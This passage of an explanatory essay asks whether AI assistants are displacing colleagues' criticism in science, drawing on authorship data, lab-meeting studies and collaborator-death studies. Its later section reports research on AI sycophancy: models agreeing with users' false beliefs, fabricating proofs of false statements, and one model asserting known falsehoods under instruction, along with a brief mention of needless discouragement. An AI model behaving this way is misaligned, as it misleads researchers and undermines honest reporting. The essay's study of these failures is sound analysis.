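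For each of 26 fields, Matsui fitted one straight line to the share of single-author papers from 2018 to 2021 and another to the share from 2022 to 2025 (ChatGPT appeared in November 2022). Matsui then subtracted the first slope from the second. A difference of +1.7 could mean that the share fell by one percentage point a year in the first period and rose by 0.7 points a year in the second. The difference was positive in 23 fields and statistically significant in 22 of them.

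| Field | Change in the yearly trend, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Engineering | +2.5 |
| Business, management and accounting | +1.9 |
| Mathematics, decision sciences, psychology, computer science | about +1.7 each |
| Physics and astronomy | 0.0 |
| Chemistry | −0.1 |
| Arts and humanities | −0.5 |

A positive difference may mean only that the decline slowed. The share of single-author papers rose after 2022 in 11 of the 26 fields. When Matsui looked only at journals and conferences that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline slowed sharply but did not reverse. Single-author papers are still a small minority.

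The differences between fields are consistent with assistants replacing coauthors. Chemists and physicists often need other people to run instruments and experiments, which an assistant cannot do. In the arts and humanities, most researchers already wrote alone, so there were fewer coauthors to replace. Engineering is at the top of the table, but it is weaker evidence than its position suggests, because its change shrinks from about 2.5 points to 0.65 in the continuously covered journals and conferences, and individual engineers became hardly any more likely to publish alone.

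Across all fields together, however, the trend for individuals did change. Before 2022, the probability that an active author would publish at least one paper alone in a given year fell by about 0.9 percentage points annually. The fall then stopped or reversed, even after Matsui adjusted for field, career length, citations and productivity. The change was at least as strong among people who had published only with coauthors for many years or for their whole careers, so it does not come only from people who regularly published alone writing more.

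Authors who began publishing alone mostly kept to topics they had worked on before. Matsui measured this by embedding distance, which uses a language model's numerical representations of two texts to indicate how different they are in meaning. In their papers after 2022, solo authors moved about as far from their earlier joint work as other authors did. But they covered a 23 percent narrower range, with an average distance of 0.089 between one author's papers, compared with 0.115 for authors who published with others. Matsui reads this as a sign that researchers now do alone part of what they used to do with others. However, the figure compares two groups of authors and does not follow the same people over time, so perhaps people with narrow interests find it easier to work alone.

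Large collaborations on COVID-19 were also winding down around the time of ChatGPT's release in 2022, which could by itself have raised the share of single-author papers. If this were the cause, the share should have recovered most in the fields where it had dipped most during the pandemic, with the largest recovery in biomedicine. Matsui found neither pattern. Mathematics had no dip and still shows one of the larger changes, while chemistry had a deep dip and no recovery.

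Low-quality papers are harder to rule out. The rebound is strongest in preprints, which appear sooner after they are written but are also an easy place to post papers that an AI has largely generated. Matsui did not assess the quality of the papers and does not claim that assistants caused the change.

### Smaller teams and larger teams

In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 144,930 articles published between 2020 and 2025 in open-access PLOS journals and Nature group journals, and estimated how much of each article's text a language model had substantially altered. Among articles with several authors, those with higher estimates tended to have fewer authors, and authors with shorter careers. The link with team size was less certain in the Nature journals.

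The estimate is based on the article's wording, so professional editing or the habits of authors whose first language is not English can also raise it. It was above zero even before ChatGPT existed. Small teams could also be a cause of AI use rather than a result, because a team of two has fewer people to share the writing. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ben-Zion and colleagues in which teams of non-native English speakers shrank after ChatGPT's release. If some of their coauthors had mainly helped with the English, science may have lost little criticism when an assistant replaced them. Research on 41.3 million papers, described by the University of Chicago, also found smaller teams on papers that used AI.

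Assistants could instead make author lists longer, because researchers can join more papers if each one takes less work. Matsui calls this the acceleration view, and notes that it includes gift authorship, the practice of listing people who contributed little. Good use of AI may also depend on expertise and resources that large teams are more likely to have. Zhang and colleagues cite Hosseinioun and colleagues (2026), who found that resources were shifting towards larger teams in connection with AI.

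The two effects can occur together, with more people working alone while the largest teams grow larger. For now, the averages lean towards smaller teams. In Matsui's data, the average number of authors per paper had long been rising, but after late 2022 it levelled off or began to fall in most fields. This shift was less uniform than the change in the trend for single-author papers.

### Conversations that author lists leave out

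Matsui's paper has a single author, so it counts as work without a human collaborator by the paper's own measure. Matsui discloses using two versions of Claude to help with the analysis code and to revise the manuscript, but also thanks colleagues and seminar participants for their comments and discussions. Several people therefore had a chance to object, which is what matters for error correction.

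The same problem arises in the noise experiment, where neither the postdoc who asked about the loudspeaker nor the group member who hated the booth would become a coauthor for a two-minute conversation. If the student consulted an assistant instead of speaking to them, the paper would list the same authors.

Author lists can also overstate how much colleagues check each other's work. On a paper with six authors, one person may have done the analysis while the other five trusted it. If one of those five is missing from the next paper, the team may not have lost any criticism. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an author list may omit people involved in a project, and they also excluded single-author papers from their sample.

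Still, authorship records are some evidence of who does the work and who might catch mistakes in it. Coauthors who write code or prepare data are well placed to notice slips. If an assistant takes over a coauthor's tasks, one fewer person opens the files, and the student's misnamed file could go unnoticed unless the assistant catches it. The records are much weaker evidence of who questions the idea behind the work.

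### How to measure substitution directly

To measure substitution, researchers would need to know what happened to questions that used to go to colleagues. Members of a lab could keep a diary for several weeks, noting each question they had about their work, whom or what they asked, and whom they would have asked without an assistant. They should be able to answer "nobody" to the last item, for questions that would otherwise have gone unasked. People are not very good at guessing what they would have done, so a stronger study would randomly choose some weeks in which the lab works without assistants and compare how many questions reached colleagues in those weeks and in the others.

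OpenAI's programme offers a larger opportunity for study. Because OpenAI planned to choose its first cohort by lottery, the applicants who won and those who lost should be alike on average. The applications covered up to 65,000 places, about five per application, so a study could probably compare whole groups of collaborators. With the members' consent, it could count the comments colleagues left on shared drafts and the questions posted in the groups' message channels. Unsuccessful applicants can still use other assistants and remain eligible for later rounds. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of having better access to an assistant for a while, and would probably understate the effect of having one at all.

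Acknowledgements could help show whether researchers across entire fields now consult fewer colleagues. Authors often thank the people who commented on a draft, as Matsui did, and a program could count those names in papers from before and after 2022. The counts would be rough, because some authors thank many people and others thank nobody, but these habits would distort the trend only if they changed over the same period.

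The 2025 study drew on 200,000 transcripts of work with Claude Code from February and August of that year. Companies such as Anthropic could also count the questions employees asked one another in chat over the same months. This would show whether the person who sent 80 to 90 percent of their questions to Claude was asking colleagues fewer than before. Sorting the questions by kind would also help, because losing a question about merging tables matters less to a team than losing a passing remark about a strange result.

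## What criticism from colleagues contributes

Researchers seldom write down what colleagues say about a strange result, but the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded many of these remarks. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology labs at an American university in the early 1990s. Before a lab meeting, he asked scientists what they thought their data meant. He then recorded the meeting and interviewed them again to see whether it had changed their minds. He relied on recordings because the scientists often could not remember how an idea had developed.

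### What happens to a surprising result

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker analysed four meetings of the largest lab, an immunology group. The presenters reported results from 70 experimental conditions (a condition is one treatment within an experiment, such as silence in the noise experiment). They had made no prediction for 30 of these, and 18 of the other 40 results were unexpected. *How Scientists Reason* (1994), Baker's master's thesis at McGill University, is a second analysis of the same meetings, but it counts 27 unexpected results and 22 expected ones. The difference shows how hard it is to establish afterwards what someone had expected. By either count, about half of the scientists' predictions were wrong.

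Most of the discussion was about unexpected results. They drew 176 exchanges between the presenter and the group, compared with 23 for expected results, counting an exchange once for each result it concerned. Baker also counted new hypotheses, all of which concerned unexpected results. Although presenters had reasoned about these results at length before anyone asked, other members of the group proposed 22 of the 41 new hypotheses and presenters proposed 19.

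The scientists seldom dismissed a surprise as a mistake. In the passages where they either built a theory on an unexpected result or tried to explain it away, they did the latter only about 10 percent of the time. Popular accounts differ. Times Higher Education reports that more than half of the experiments discussed in Dunbar's recordings, which he analysed over six years, had unexpected results. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Better Science Through Failure*, which retells a magazine article, the researchers almost always blamed mistakes, even when the anomaly kept coming back. The chapter and the thesis are better sources, but their figures come from only four meetings. Scientists may also suspect a mistake at first and drop that suspicion before they present the result. Suspecting a mistake is sensible, and in the noise experiment it would have led the student to the misnamed file.

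Colleagues also changed what presenters concluded. In a lab that studied HIV, a postdoc presented 11 conclusions about how the virus works, drawn from five sets of findings. Colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of the 11. Dunbar saw such challenges in all four labs. He argues that they make up for the trouble individuals have thinking of other conclusions that the same data would support. He did not check whether the revised conclusions were more accurate than the originals.

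Some of what the groups contributed came from their own past work. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings, and only two compared biology with something outside it. Forty compared two things within the same organism, and in 22 of those the scientists were recalling an earlier experiment from their own lab. The postdoc in the noise experiment drew on the same kind of memory when he thought of the loudspeaker.

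The meetings had shortcomings too. Thirteen of the 27 unexpected results Baker counted led to no new hypothesis, and the scientists often left surprises in control conditions unexplained. Researchers compare the treatment with the control condition, and Baker warns that ignoring a surprise in the control can lead to false conclusions about the treatment. The silent booth is the control condition in the noise experiment, so a meeting like these could have missed the problem.

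These labs were probably better at criticism than most. Dunbar chose them because their leaders were famous for innovative work, and Baker chose one of her two presenters because he made an important discovery during one of the meetings.

### When a helpful colleague dies

The recordings show that colleagues change one another's conclusions, but not whether this improves the research. Testing that would require taking helpful colleagues away from some scientists and not from others. The death of a colleague approximates such an experiment, because its timing usually has little to do with how well the collaboration is going.

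Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied 149 immunologists who died between 1978 and 2008. To measure how helpful they had been, he counted how often authors thanked them in the acknowledgements of *The Journal of Immunology*. He called immunologists helpful if they had ever been among the 20 percent most thanked in a year, and productive if they had ever reached the top 5 percent both in citations and in output weighted by the standing of the journals. This gave him four groups:

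- 35 "all-stars", who were both productive and helpful
- 28 "mavens", who were helpful but had average output
- 17 "lone wolves", who were productive but not especially helpful
- 69 "nonstars", who were neither

He matched each immunologist who had died with a similar one who was still alive, and followed the coauthors of both. His main measure was the number of papers a coauthor published each year without the person who died, weighting each paper by how often other papers cite its journal.

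On this measure, the output of all-stars' coauthors fell 16 percent relative to that of nonstars' coauthors, and the output of mavens' coauthors fell 14 percent. The death of a lone wolf made no detectable difference. Coauthors generally published fewer papers after a death, but the drop was not significantly larger when the person had been helpful. The coauthors of helpful people did publish in less prominent journals than other bereaved coauthors, and their later papers received 22 to 27 percent fewer citations.

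Authors sometimes thank people for being powerful, but the loss of a powerful patron probably doesn't explain the harm to the coauthors. Lone wolves were eminent too, and losing them did no detectable harm. The results also barely changed when Oettl left out everyone who had sat on the journal's editorial board.

He then sorted the acknowledgements by the kind of help they mentioned. The table gives the additional change in coauthors' weighted output when the person who died had been among the most thanked for that kind of help:

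| Kind of help | Change in output | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comments, criticism and advice | −15% | Strong |
| Tests, tools and techniques | −14% | Weak |
| Materials, such as cells and antibodies | −10% | Moderate |
| Routine technical assistance | −4% | Could be chance |

Criticism and advice rank first, which fits Oettl's view that they are harder to replace than a supply of antibodies. But the ranking is only suggestive, because the margins of error overlap widely and he analysed each kind of help separately, although the same person often gave several kinds.

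None of these measures counts mistakes. A paper can end up in a lesser journal because it is dull, and a colleague's advice can make a paper more interesting without making it more accurate. Oettl's results are good evidence that helpful colleagues improve research as journals and other scientists judge it, and they probably do so partly by catching errors.

An earlier study, *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), found a smaller effect. After 112 eminent life scientists died suddenly, their coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. One likely reason for the difference is that this average includes eminent scientists who were not especially helpful. The fall was no greater when the dead scientist had been well connected to the main American funder of medical research, so loss of access to funding is unlikely to explain it. The fall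 was greater for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas they could not replace.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, looked more closely at this pattern in 9,263 pairs, each consisting of a coauthor and one of 63 eminent life scientists who had died unexpectedly. They measured the intellectual distance within each pair by comparing the journals the two had published in. The closest 40 percent of coauthors lost about 18 percent of their journal-weighted output compared with those at a middling distance. The most distant 15 percent had no significant loss of quality, but they published 13.5 percent fewer papers than the middle group. Si and Wang suggest that close colleagues pass on a deep understanding of the problem, while distant ones supply skills that the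 coauthor lacks. With three other measures of distance, the losses among close coauthors were mostly too small to detect, which Si and Wang attribute to those measures sorting the pairs less accurately.

If the main result is right, the most valuable critic for ambitious work is often someone who knows the same literature. This seems to conflict with Longino's argument that a group needs outsiders to question its assumptions. But the data include no true outsiders, because everyone in them had written at least one paper with the person who died. Citations are also a poor way to detect a field's mistaken assumptions, because the people who cite a paper share them.

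These percentages also do not predict what happens when researchers consult assistants instead of colleagues. A colleague's death permanently removes their ideas, encouragement and labour all at once, whereas a researcher who asks an assistant misses one conversation and can still talk to the colleague the next day.

### Professors and their students

Just working in the same building as good scientists may matter much less. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing scientists from German universities, and some departments lost far more people than others. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) compared the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed. He found no evidence that their productivity depended on the number or quality of their local colleagues.

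An earlier version of the research, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, adds two findings that limit this conclusion. The quality of the local faculty was very important for doctoral students, who did not yet have contacts elsewhere, and professors depended strongly on the quality of their coauthors, wherever those coauthors worked. An established professor who stops chatting in the corridor may therefore lose little, as long as they still send drafts to people they trust, but the student with the noise experiment has nobody to send hers to. If Hong and Drew are right that early-career scientists have the most reason to try out ideas on an assistant, the researchers who most need colleagues will also be the ones who most often consult an assistant instead.

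Productivity is a poor measure of a corridor conversation's value, though. The postdoc's question about the loudspeaker may keep the student from publishing a false result, which leaves her with one paper fewer. In a study that measures output, his question would look harmful or not show up.

### Arguments and dissent

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner test of whether discussion corrects errors, because the experimenter knows the right answer. In one version of a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

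For *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this kind of task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9 percent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 percent of the groups. One member knowing the answer and the rest accepting it would explain only part of the groups' success. If each person has a 9 percent chance of solving the task alone, only about 38 percent of groups of five and 43 percent of groups of six would contain someone who could. The other successful groups must have worked out the answer by talking. Moshman and Geil likewise credit the exchange of arguments, not imitation or pressure to agree.

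In the puzzle, as in research, people look for evidence that fits their idea and overlook evidence that could refute it. But the puzzle has an answer that most people accept once someone explains it. Slips can often be settled the same way, as can some faults of method. Discussion may help less with faults of framing, because a good explanation alone can't settle a question such as whether a soundproof booth is a neutral place to learn words.

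Discussion also depends on someone disagreeing, and it seems to matter whether the disagreement is sincere. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to argue against the majority, using three versions of this devil's advocate role. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any of the three versions did. In related work, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

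One explanation is that listeners can dismiss a role-player's objections as part of the role, whereas a colleague who really believes the result is wrong might be right and will raise the objection again. The experiments were short and the participants had no stake in the question, so the difference could be larger or smaller among researchers who know each other.

### What colleagues cost

Colleagues can also prevent criticism. Dunbar noticed that the senior scientist often played a crucial part in developing new ideas at lab meetings. This helps when the scientist is right, but a doctoral student who depends on them for a salary and a reference has good reason to keep quiet when they are wrong.

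Deference can affect a whole field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay and two coauthors again studied the deaths of eminent life scientists, this time looking at researchers who had never worked with them. After a death, these outsiders published about 8 percent more papers in the scientist's area, and the additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Although the deaths deprived close collaborators of ideas, they apparently also made room for outsiders with different ideas.

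Even without a dominant leader, members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they set aside their doubts and stop weighing the alternatives. The psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word "groupthink" for this. The noise team is at some risk, since everyone is excited about the result and several of them helped to produce it.

Criticism from colleagues can also be slow to arrive. The immunology lab in Dunbar's study had 22 postdocs and five doctoral students, and it met once a week. If one of them presented at each meeting, each would get the group's full attention about twice a year, so a mistake made the week after a presentation could affect six months of experiments.

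Some colleagues simply take up time. When Oettl analysed the lone wolves separately, their coauthors' weighted output rose by about 12 percent after the lone wolf died, perhaps because the coauthors had more time for their own work. With only 17 lone wolves, this could easily be chance, and the rise was no longer significant when he analysed all four groups together.

### What an assistant could supply

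In principle, an assistant could do much of what the immunologists did for one another in those meetings. It can propose other explanations for a surprising result, point out that the data support a narrower conclusion, or notice that nobody has run the test that could disprove the hypothesis. It can do this the evening the result comes in, without embarrassing the student. It could also keep a record of the discussion. In Dunbar's interviews after the meetings, the scientists rarely remembered the analogies that had come up, so a lab may be losing useful ideas every week.

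An assistant is less able than a colleague to describe the lab's earlier experiments, because it has access only to what somebody has recorded. It also cannot supply materials such as antibodies.

Sincere dissent is the part of colleagues' criticism that an assistant seems least likely to replace. An assistant that criticises a result because the student asked it to is in much the same position as Nemeth's devil's advocate, and the student may find its criticism just as easy to dismiss. Unprompted disagreement might carry more weight, if assistants offer it.

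Colleagues also learn from the work they criticise. Baker notes that the lab meetings were partly meant to keep members informed about each other's work. A member who hears about the noise experiment on Monday may come across an article about soundproof booths on Thursday and remember the experiment. If the student had taken her result only to an assistant, that member would not know that the article mattered to anyone.

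## Whether assistants disagree with the people who consult them

If the student asks an assistant why café noise improved her volunteers' memory, a compliant assistant would offer her five mechanisms without first questioning whether it did, as a critical one would. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

### How training can reward agreement

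To turn a model trained to predict text into an assistant, a developer typically shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers get high scores from it. Suppose that in 55 out of 100 choices between otherwise equally good answers, people pick the one that agrees with them. The reward model will then score agreement slightly higher. Because training repeatedly adjusts the assistant to raise its score, the assistant can end up agreeing far more than the people who made the choices would have wanted.

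Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which models were 49 percent more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants preferred the sycophantic models even when the advice was bad. The advice was about personal relationships, where a friend might also hesitate to disagree. Anthropic concluded in a research paper, quoted by the Associated Press (2026), that people's preference for agreement probably causes part of this sycophancy.

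Training a model for another purpose can also make it more sycophantic. According to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared each with the original version. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs.

### How the question steers the answer

In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as which of two names to give a cat. The models could answer only yes or no, and Parikh asked about both options to cancel out each model's own preference. When the user had already settled on the name Luna, models agreed that it was the better choice 24 percentage points more often than when the user asked neutrally. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

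The increase in agreement can grow during training. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a version from each stage, it rose from 19 to 42 points during the stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Many newer models agree less often when a user asks for confirmation. When asked "Luna is the better choice, right?", Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than when asked the neutral question, and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed 28 points less often. But when the sentence ended in "maybe?", Claude Fable 5 agreed 14 points more often than when asked the neutral question. Parikh thinks such models are reacting to the form of the sentence, since they still go along with a preference stated in other words. If developers have trained them on questions of roughly this form, a test that uses the same form will make it look as if the models no longer go along with users' preferences.

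These results show only that wording changes the answer, because agreeing about a cat's name isn't a mistake. Other tests use questions with right answers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that three models had answered correctly. The models changed more of their answers when users stated a wrong opinion over several rounds than when users stated it once. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved probability exercises after reading a wrong suggestion. Their performance fell by 34 percent when the suggestion came with a justification taken from another model's failed attempt, compared with 11 and 7 percent for two other ways of presenting it.

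Researchers tend to apply the stronger kinds of pressure. They discuss a project over many messages, and their drafts are full of plausible reasons.

### Requests to prove false statements

Mathematics allows a stricter test because a statement can be proved false. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 problems from 2025 competitions so that each asked for a proof of a plausible but false statement. GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still produced a "proof" 29 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

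The models went along with false statements more often when the original problem was too hard for them. On problems that called for a full proof, GPT-5 did so 48 percent of the time when it had failed to solve the true version and 22 percent of the time when it had succeeded. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some apparent flattery is really an uncertain model conforming to what the user says. That explanation fits the 48 percent figure better than the 22 percent figure, which covers cases where the model could prove the true version. More capable models should be uncertain less often, but they won't necessarily be less sycophantic.

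MathArena, a platform that continually tests models on new mathematics, has moved the same idea closer to research. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes its BrokenArXiv test, which takes claims from the abstracts of papers posted between February and April 2026 and changes them so that they are false. A model passes if it recognises that the claim is false or admits that it can't prove it. The table sets these results beside the same models' scores on genuine research questions:

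| Model | Did not claim to prove the false statement | Answered research questions correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 14% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 58% |

Ability alone doesn't explain the differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost as many research questions as GPT-5.4, but claimed to prove many more false statements. GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4, and developers have released several newer models since.

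The test contains only false statements, so a model that refused every request for a proof would score 100 percent. It also allows only one exchange and no web search, whereas a mathematician could question a suspicious step in a follow-up message. Still, a researcher who asks for a proof usually believes the statement, and most of these models would have strengthened a mistaken belief.

### Hypotheses that something has no effect

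An assistant can also fail to disagree by never suggesting the null hypothesis, which is the claim that an effect or relationship is absent. In the noise experiment, the null hypothesis would be that noise makes no difference to memory. Anyone who took it seriously would have looked for another cause of the gap.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models propose such hypotheses. The team collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's hypotheses and, separately, its background and the puzzle it addressed. The team discarded cases where the background or puzzle gave the paper's hypothesis away, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the background and puzzle alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models,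 which work through a problem before they answer, and two were research agents that search the web.

Every model, with or without web search, proposed null hypotheses less often than the human authors did. Bao and colleagues attribute the difference to journals publishing few null results, which leaves few in the models' training data. Much of what scientists know about failed ideas also exists only in notebooks and conversations.

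But the instructions may have made the gap larger by asking for hypotheses that were publishable, novel and creative. A prediction of no effect rarely sounds like any of those. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so some authors may have already known that they had found no effect when they described what they expected. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. The result is weak evidence of how a current model would answer if asked whether an effect could be zero.

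Ordinary chat models proposed hypotheses that closely resembled one another. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses, but Bao and colleagues could not establish whether the range was as wide as human scientists'.

They then invited the 112,101 scientists who had written the papers to judge the ideas, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied usable ratings. Each scientist received five AI-generated hypotheses about their own puzzle and rated how novel, testable and likely to be true each one was, and how willing they would be to adopt it. This produced 25,139 sets of ratings. Only about 6 percent of those invited took part, but they resembled the rest in age, productivity, citations and earlier work involving AI.

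The scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own. They considered these ideas less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them than other ideas they had rated equal in quality. An idea's probability of being true counted about two and a half times as much as its novelty. The preference for similar ideas may partly reflect good judgment, because the scientists had already tested their own hypotheses and may have known that a similar one was right. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the AI's ideas, although they rated them no lower in quality.

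Finally, Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the same ideas. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the systems gave most ideas similar, slightly favourable scores. Such scores don't help a researcher decide which of ten ideas to drop. However, part of the disagreement could come from the scientists' fondness for their own ideas, and human experts don't agree closely either. When two conference reviewers compared the same pair of papers, they preferred the same one only 61 percent of the time. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings reached 62 to 69 percent on pairs of biology ideas, so automated judges are weak at least partly because of how they are trained.

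### Null claims before and after ChatGPT

If assistants steer researchers away from null hypotheses, published papers might contain fewer null claims. Bao and colleagues searched the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74 percent of medical abstracts and 77 percent of social science abstracts contained no null claim. These shares had been falling before ChatGPT's release and rose afterwards, more steeply in medicine, where papers that involve AI are also more common.

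Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models, but a comparison of before and after can't establish that. Anything else that changed around 2022 could have contributed, such as the mix of journals or the end of the surge in pandemic research. Many papers from 2023 report studies designed before ChatGPT existed. The measure of AI use counts papers that have AI as a method or topic, so it misses researchers who only ask an assistant for advice. Even if assistants are the cause, they may be changing how researchers write abstracts more than what they study, because an assistant asked to make an abstract punchier may cut the sentence about what didn't work. The software used to find null claims was also trained on sentences written by a model, and may be less accurate on real abstracts.

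A better test would compare papers that the same authors wrote with and without an assistant, and check whether the abstracts leave out null results that the full text reports.

Bao and colleagues also built a simulation of what could happen to a field that uses a lot of AI. In it, many studies estimate the size of the same effect, and the field's expected squared error is

B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

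Here n is the number of studies, B is a bias they all share, σ is the typical random error of one study, and ρ is the share of that error's variance that the studies have in common. Adding studies reduces only the last term. If ρ is 0.2, even a million studies reduce random error no more than five independent ones would.

More AI use increases n in the simulation, but it also increases ρ, the shared bias and the rate at which null results go unpublished. With full automation, 98 percent of the results in the lower half of the range go unpublished. If noise had no effect on memory, the average published study would then report a positive effect about three quarters as large as a single study's typical error. Published estimates of large effects would hardly change, because few studies of them produce results that look null.

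In the simulation, the field does best with a mixture of human and AI research, and with less AI if it already has many studies. Full automation scores 0.47 when null results are suppressed and 0.76 when they are not, where 1 means no error. These scores follow from the simulation's assumptions. Bao and colleagues say they based the 98 percent figure on their findings, but their survey measured how rarely models propose null hypotheses, not how often researchers who find no effect fail to publish. The simulation shows how the damage could happen but does not establish that it is happening.

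### When both sides lean towards agreement

If scientists like ideas that resemble their own, and assistants tend to support what the user already believes, a conversation can make a scientist more confident without adding any evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that this can happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

They used another of Wason's puzzles, in which people try to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In this version, the rule was that all three numbers are even. Suppose a participant thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The first rule permits fewer sequences, so each one is more probable under that rule, say four times as probable. She tells the assistant that her guess is the first rule, and it gives her 8-10-12 as another example. If she reasons correctly from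 these odds, her confidence in the guess rises from 50 to 80 percent, and then to 94 percent after a second such example. But the assistant chose the examples to fit her guess, so they are not evidence for or against it. A random even sequence such as 4-18-2 would have ruled it out.

She wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths prove that if many people make this assumption, and state each hypothesis with a probability that matches how strongly they believe it, their average belief does not change. But people become surer of their guesses, whether or not they are right.

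In their experiment, 557 people worked on the puzzle with GPT-5.1 for three rounds. The main results were:

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm the guess. The difference between contradicting and confirming examples (14.1 versus 8.4 percent) could be chance, but the advantage of random examples over the default chatbot is too large to be chance. The puzzle was abstract, and nothing depended on the answer. Researchers know more about their own questions, but they also have more reason to want their guesses to be right.

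In September 2025, a writer using the name eggsyntax published *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers interested in AI. The post warns that a growing number of people wrongly believe they have made an important breakthrough with a language model's help, and that far more have been fooled than have succeeded. One reader commented that the warning signs matched a project they had been deeply immersed in. They felt crushed and humiliated, and had not realised this was happening to enough people to need a warning.

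The companion post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* describes a related experience in which people come to believe their chatbot has become conscious, often after it chooses a name for itself.

These posts show that the problem exists, but not how common it is, since nobody counted the false breakthroughs or the real ones. Many of the people affected may also have been working without colleagues, which would make them a poor guide to what happens in a research group. The student has a supervisor and a weekly meeting, so she is more at risk of a milder form of the problem, where she arrives at the meeting with a polished explanation and more confidence than her data justify. Better models don't make false breakthroughs easier to recognise, because when an assistant can answer most research-level questions in mathematics, an AI's involvement in a proof is no longer a sign that the proof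 is wrong.

### Criticism from something with no career

There is a good case that assistants can disagree more freely than colleagues. Colleagues may defer to a senior scientist, or attack an idea because it competes with their own. Hong and Drew, who worry about researchers relying on assistants, concede that an assistant has no ego to defend and no stake in office politics. It loses nothing by telling a famous scientist that the control condition is flawed, and anyone can ask it to look for objections.

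The evidence is strongest for asking the assistant to disagree. In Batista and Griffiths' experiment, instructing the chatbot to contradict the user's guess made participants less confident, and more of them found the rule than with the default chatbot. Petrov and colleagues found that changing the instructions and adding training each reduced the number of false proofs considerably, though neither eliminated them. But users may give an objection they requested no more weight than one from a devil's advocate.

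Some evidence suggests that assistants also disagree without being asked more often than they used to. GPT-5.5 declined to "prove" nearly three quarters of the false statements in BrokenArXiv, although nobody had told it they were false. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more often dismissive or needlessly discouraging. Progress is uneven, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low.

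The claim about seniority is plausible, but none of these studies tested it by varying the user's rank. An assistant has no career to protect and no reason to fear a professor, but deference can have other causes. The models in Parikh's experiment went along with users even though the only information they had about them was their preferences. An assistant like that would agree with the professor and the doctoral student alike in their separate conversations. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make assistants agreeable, because customers have so far shown a preference for being told they are right.

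## Whether research ideas become more alike

Researchers' ideas become more alike when an assistant supplies them, whereas an assistant that only agreed with its users would leave their ideas as different as before. Suppose ten students in different labs each find that café noise seems to improve memory, and each asks an assistant why. If it tells them all that noise raises alertness, all ten labs may test alertness and none may consider whether the booth explains the result.

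Idea diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another, regardless of how good each one is. Homogenization is a fall in idea diversity across people. It can happen while each person's ideas improve, which makes it hard for the people involved to notice. For example, each of the ten students may have received a better explanation than she would have thought of alone.

### Measuring how much ideas differ

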